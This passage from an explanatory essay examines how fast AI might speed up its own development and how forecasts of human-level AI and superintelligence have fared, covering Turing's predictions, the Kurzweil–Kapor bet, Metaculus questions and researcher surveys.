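The 9% figure comes from comparing two dates. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by the time of Anthropic's survey, the company's researchers were reporting a fourfold productivity gain. That works out to about 9% per point, compounded over 16 points. A rate of 15% per point would have produced more than a ninefold gain.

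Changing the assumptions gives quite different answers:

| Assumption | Rise in research productivity per point |
|---|---|
| Fourfold gain, spread evenly over 16 points | 9% |
| Twofold gain, spread evenly over 16 points | 4% |
| Fourfold gain for researchers, who account for a third of research effort | 3% |
| Fourfold gain, all of it over the last 8 points | 19% |

A twofold gain is the top of the range in METR's survey of technical workers. The third row accounts for the chips that research also needs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training a model. If a 1% gain in researchers' output adds only a third of 1% to total research effort, a fourfold gain multiplies the total by the cube root of four, or about 1.6. On either assumption, the feedback is well below 15%.

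The last row supports the opposite conclusion. An average over 16 points hides any recent change, and AI has probably become more useful with each step, since a model that can run a whole experiment saves more time than one that completes a line of code. If the whole gain came in the second half of the period, the feedback would already have passed the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues see a sign of this growing usefulness in OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The increase shows that OpenAI considers the models worth the expense, but it doesn't show how much they speed up its research.

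If AI were greatly speeding up its own development, we might expect models to improve at an accelerating rate. Anthropic says that they are, and cites METR's time horizons. But METR's time horizons and Epoch's index both began rising faster in 2024, when Claude was writing almost none of Anthropic's code, so something else must have started the acceleration, such as reasoning models or greater spending on chips. Since then, the best score on Epoch's index has risen at a fairly steady rate. AI may still be helping a great deal, because if each improvement is harder to find than the last, researchers need more and more help to keep up the same pace.

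Acceleration might also be confined to some abilities, at least at first. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which AI gets better at optimising code, uses that skill to find more efficient ways of training AI, and so becomes better still at optimising code. This loop doesn't require AI to get better at running a business or judging a legal dispute, so it could continue for some time without producing superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

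The available evidence isn't enough to establish how strong the feedback is. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers existing evidence insufficient for measuring or forecasting the automation of AI research, and warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. To improve the evidence, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories could run a controlled trial in which some researchers get a more capable model than others, or publish how much they spend on running AI for research, for which there are no public data. They also suggest an easier option, which is to ask laboratory managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers and the same number of chips.

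## What have forecasters expected, and how have the forecasts fared?

Nobody can yet measure how strongly AI speeds up its own development, so most claims about when it will reach or pass human level are forecasts. Some forecasters have predicted when a machine would pass the Turing test. Others have given dates for human-level AI, or estimated how long the step from there to superintelligence would take. Only some of the dates predicted for the test have passed, and whether those predictions were right depends on which version of the test the forecaster meant.

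### Turing's two predictions

In 1950, Turing predicted that within about fifty years, computers would play the imitation game well enough that an average interrogator would identify them correctly no more than 70% of the time after five minutes of questioning. Some writers use this forecast as a pass mark. He expected the computers to need a storage capacity of about 10⁹, which is about 125 megabytes because he measured storage in binary digits. That was about 6,000 times the capacity of the Manchester computer of his day, which stored about 165,000 digits.

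He was right about the hardware. An ordinary desktop computer had roughly that much memory in 2000, but nobody knew how to program one to hold a conversation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the programs that competed for the Loebner Prize fell far short of Turing's standard, and fairly simple questions exposed them all. PC Therapist fooled half of its judges in 1991, and a program called Cleverbot did better in 2011, but both trials were too small to show how the programs would do against interrogators in general.

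The San Diego experiments with GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 provide the first strong evidence that a machine has met the terms of Turing's forecast, about 25 years later than he predicted. Llama 3.1 also takes up more than 6,000 times as much storage as he thought necessary.

Turing also predicted in the same passage that by the end of the century one would be able to "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". People now casually say that a chatbot is thinking, but anyone who seriously claims it can still expect to be contradicted, as Chen and his co-authors found.

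Turing sounded far less optimistic in his 1952 broadcast. According to IEEE Spectrum, the mathematician Max Newman asked him about a test with "no questions barred", and Turing replied that it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood any chance, which means 2052 at the earliest.

The two predictions are compatible if they concern different levels of success. Turing's 1950 prediction was about a machine that would mislead an average person three times in ten after a short chat. His 1952 prediction was about one that could hold its own against a judge who could question it on anything. Proudfoot's entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science likewise applies the 100-year prediction to the unrestricted test. The range of subjects can't be the main difference, because the 1950 interrogator could already ask about almost anything.

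Turing may also have become more careful. A BBC producer who met him in 1950 suspected that a bad reaction to his paper was making him "excessively cautious".

Machines passed the short test about 25 years later than Turing predicted. They may still pass the harder test, which involves long questioning by determined judges, before 2052, which would be earlier than he predicted.

### Kurzweil's bet with Kapor

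Ray Kurzweil forecast that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and he treats passing as the arrival of human-level AI. In a passage quoted in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he wrote that computers would pass by the end of the 2020s, "indicating intelligence indistinguishable from that of biological humans". He has kept to that date. On the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil* episode, he said he thought fifteen minutes was too short for the test.

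In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) wagered $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test. The money goes to Kurzweil's foundation if he wins and to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins. Kapor argued that a computer could not pass because it would not understand subtle human experiences and emotions. His argument now looks weaker than it did in 2002, because the San Diego judges were least accurate when they asked about human experiences. He could still win, because the bet's rules are much stricter than those of any published experiment.

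Under the rules in Kurzweil's *A wager on the Turing test* (2002), each bettor appoints one member of a committee, and those two choose a third. The committee picks three judges and three human witnesses whom the judges don't know. Each judge interviews the computer and the three witnesses by text for two hours each, so a trial involves 24 hours of interviews. A full session has at least three trials.

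After the interviews, each judge says whether each candidate is human or machine and ranks the four from least to most human. The computer has to meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges say it is human.
- Its median rank is at least as high as the median ranks of two of the three people.

The ranking is the harder condition for a good mimic to meet. If each judge independently had an 80% chance of calling the computer human, it would meet the first condition in about 90% of trials. To meet the second, it has to rank in the top half of the four contestants. A machine exactly as convincing as the people would do that somewhat more than half the time, because ties help it a little. The published rules don't say how many trials the computer must pass. If it had to pass three in a row and had a one in two chance in each, it would succeed one time in eight.

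The San Diego tests don't settle the bet between Kurzweil and Kapor, because the longest games lasted fifteen minutes and the bet calls for two-hour interviews. At the same pace, an interview that long would contain about 176 messages. The committee could also choose judges who know how to expose a language model, whereas Jones and Bergen used students and members of the public. The persona prompt would probably be allowed, because the rules let every candidate invent a life story.

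Kurzweil declined to claim victory in 2014, when the University of Reading announced that Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. He or another committee member can call an early session but must pay for it or raise the money. Otherwise the final session takes place in 2029.

Play-money bettors on the website Manifold have been divided about the result. In July 2025, the market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* put his chance at 60%. That November, the page for *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* listed two similar questions at 52% and 55%. GPT-4.5 had by then passed a shorter test in San Diego, so these bettors evidently thought the longer one was much harder. The figures are too old to reflect the models of 2026.

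### The Metaculus questions

Metaculus is a website that combines people's forecasts of events. Two of its questions ask when a general AI system will arrive, and both include a Turing test among several requirements.

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, set the easier of the two. A single system must do all of the following:

- Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver award, which was for a program that judges could not tell from a person in a text conversation.
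- Score at least 90% on a set of Winograd's puzzles about what a pronoun refers to.
- Do as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, by looking at images of the pages.
- Learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms of its first level, with less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be unified, so that it could, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question or describe what it is doing in the game.

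Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) requires much more. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which participants can exchange text, images and audio, and judges try to expose the machine with difficult questions. It must also answer questions accurately across dozens of academic subjects and solve programming problems like those in job interviews. Finally, it must be able to control a robot that assembles a detailed model car from written instructions.

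The median forecasts have moved a long way, and not always in the same direction. The Decoder reports that in early 2020 forecasters expected weakly general AI in 2050. By July 2023 they expected it in January 2026, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023). The later medians come from copies of the site:

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
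|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | January 2026 | – |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | – |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

No system had satisfied the question by the median date of January 2026. Forecasters give a median date an even chance of being too early, so this miss alone doesn't make the forecast bad. But the median also kept moving later. In December 2024, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* showed a median two years away, and ten months later it was still two years away.

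The median forecast for the harder question changed more. It moved more than three years later between February and October 2025, then more than two and a half years earlier. The number of forecasters grew from about 1,500 to 1,900 over the whole period, so some of the movement may come from new forecasters joining rather than existing ones changing their minds. The range covering the middle half of the forecasts also narrowed, from 2028 to 2045 in October 2025 to 2028 to 2036 in the second half of 2026.

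### Why these questions stayed open after machines had passed

Ethan Mollick, who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, thinks the Turing-test part of the easier question has already been met. In a February 2026 post relayed by Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he said that models had met three of the four requirements and only the video game remained. He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the pronoun puzzles and GPT-4 with the exam.

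Those are three different models, and the question requires one. This problem is fairly minor, since a newer model could probably manage the puzzles and the exam too. The Turing test is a bigger problem. The Loebner judges had asked Winograd's puzzles in past contests, so the site's administrators read the requirement as a test by reasonably well-informed judges who try to expose the machine. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that this made it the hardest of the four requirements, because it was the only one with an opponent. Unlike a game, which is equally difficult every time, a judge can keep attacking a weakness after discovering it.

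Other forecasters have set the standard even higher. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) defined the arrival of AGI as the moment when somebody develops a system that can pass an adversarial test against a human in the top 5%, who may also consult experts on various topics. A shy 19-year-old persona would be little use in such a test, because the machine would have to match the quality of the expert advice.

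The short tests surprised these forecasters less than the headlines suggest, because they had never regarded five minutes of small talk as the milestone. After GPT-4.5's results appeared in the spring of 2025, the median for weakly general AI still moved later that year. If most forecasters had thought that passing as human in a casual conversation showed general intelligence, they would have considered the question nearly resolved.

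An unresolved forecasting question is also weak evidence that machines lack the ability it describes. Someone has to organise a two-hour test with skilled judges, and the Loebner Prize no longer runs. Developers have little reason to make a chatbot play a 1984 Atari game under the required conditions. A laboratory could therefore have a model that meets every requirement without anyone having checked. The model-car requirement may delay resolution of the harder question for a different reason. A system might excel at any office job while the available robot hands are too clumsy to handle small parts.

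### How long forecasters expect AI to stay at human level

In *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021), a Metaculus user called casens asked how long after the creation of weakly general AI somebody will create an AI that can do any human task at least as well as the best human at it. The median forecast was 42 months in November 2024, 30 in July 2025, 33 that October and 28 in the second half of 2026.

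The forecasts vary widely around these medians. In the latest figures, the middle half runs from about eight months to nearly ten years. In July 2025, forecasters gave a 12% chance that the step would take more than fifty years and about a 1% chance that it would take less than a day. Most forecasters expect what Bostrom calls a moderate takeoff.

The Metaculus forecasts don't fit together very well. Adding 28 months to September 2027 gives January 2030 for an AI that matches the best human at everything. Yet the median for the first general AI, which has to do far less, is ten months later. In October 2025 the mismatch was almost three years. Medians of lopsided forecasts don't add up exactly, and only 357 people answered the question about the gap, compared with 1,900 for general AI. Even so, the order seems wrong, because an AI that matches the best human at every task should be able to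 build a model car, which is one of the requirements for general AI.

Surveys of researchers give much longer gaps. The survey in Bostrom's book, which he ran with Vincent Müller in 2012 and 2013, counted AI as human-level if it could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Its overall answers, a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of that point and 75% within thirty, fit a simple pattern in which the chance of still waiting halves every fifteen years:

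1 − 0.5^(2/15) ≈ 9% and 1 − 0.5^(30/15) = 75%

So the median gap would be about fifteen years. The leading researchers' more cautious answers imply about thirty.

AI Impacts asked researchers a similar question in 2022, using a stricter definition of human-level AI. The median answers gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of human-level AI, and a 60% chance within thirty. These answers imply a gap of a little over twenty years between the two milestones. In AI Impacts' much larger 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the forecast date for human-level AI moved from 2060 to 2047.

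The shortest gap comes from *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, an AI outperforms the best human programmers in March 2027, and superintelligence arrives around the end of that year. The group considered 2027 the most likely year, but its members' median forecasts were later.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and a group of forecasters with strong records ("superforecasters"). According to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the experts' median date for AGI was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

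| Forecast | Made in | What counts as reaching the starting point | Median date | Time to superintelligence* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 | 10% within 2 years, 75% within 30 |
| AI Impacts | 2022 | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2060 | 10% within 2 years, 60% within 30 |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | The same | 2047 | – |
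| AI Futures Project | 2025 | Programming, better than the best humans | March 2027 (in the scenario) | About 9 months |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 2026 | Every mainly non-physical occupation, better than nine in ten professionals | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters)* | – |
| Metaculus | 2026 | Four tests of weakly general AI | September 2027 | 28 months |

\* Assumes that AI reaches the starting point. The Forecasting Research Institute's dates assume that this happens before 2100.

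The Institute's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the experts' median chance of that was 80%. If half of that 80% falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, and AGI becomes more likely than not only later. Reading "AGI by 2050" as an even bet therefore overstates the panel's confidence.

The estimates of the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence depend on a stronger condition, that human-level AI arrives at all. A researcher who thinks it probably never will can still predict that superintelligence would follow within two years if it did.

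### Definitions and disagreements

Forecasters who agree completely about the future of AI can give different dates for human-level AI if they define it differently. Suppose two people both expect AI to match typical workers in most jobs in 2030, outperform nearly every professional in 2036 and become superintelligent in 2038. If the first defines human level as matching typical workers and the second as outperforming nearly every professional, their dates will be six years apart. The first will also say that AI stays at human level for eight years, and the second will say two.

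Wording has a large effect on forecasts even when the definitions are nearly the same. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts randomly assigned researchers to one of two questions. It asked some when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined answer for a 50% chance was 2047. It asked the others the same question about every occupation, and their answer was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Random assignment made the two groups similar, so the 69-year difference must come almost entirely from how people think about "tasks" and "occupations". It is larger than most of the differences between surveys.

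This is a good reason not to read much into the exact year in any survey. It also makes it harder to tell whether researchers changed their minds about AI or pictured something different when they answered.

Different definitions of human-level AI don't fully explain why the forecasts differ. If they did, the forecasts with the most demanding definitions should have the shortest gaps between human-level AI and superintelligence, because an AI that beats everyone at every task has less far to go. But AI Impacts' respondents started from a very demanding standard and still thought there was a 40% chance that superintelligence would take more than thirty years. Metaculus forecasters started from an exam, some puzzles, a video game and a conversation, and their median gap was just over two years. The two groups probably disagree about how fast AI improves once it can do human work.

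Some of this disagreement may reflect who answered and when. People who choose to forecast AI on a website may be more excited about it than the average researcher, and both surveys that asked about the gap ended before ChatGPT appeared. The more recent expert panel still has a late median date for AGI, but the Forecasting Research Institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. An early date also doesn't have to go with a short gap. Kurzweil expects human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity, his term for a far more dramatic transformation, in 2045.

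None of the forecasts of the gap has been tested yet, and people will disagree about when to start counting. If Chen and his co-authors were right that general intelligence had arrived by February 2026, the 28 months in the Metaculus forecast would end in June 2028 and the thirty years in the older surveys in 2056. A forecaster who thinks AI is still below human level would say neither period has begun.
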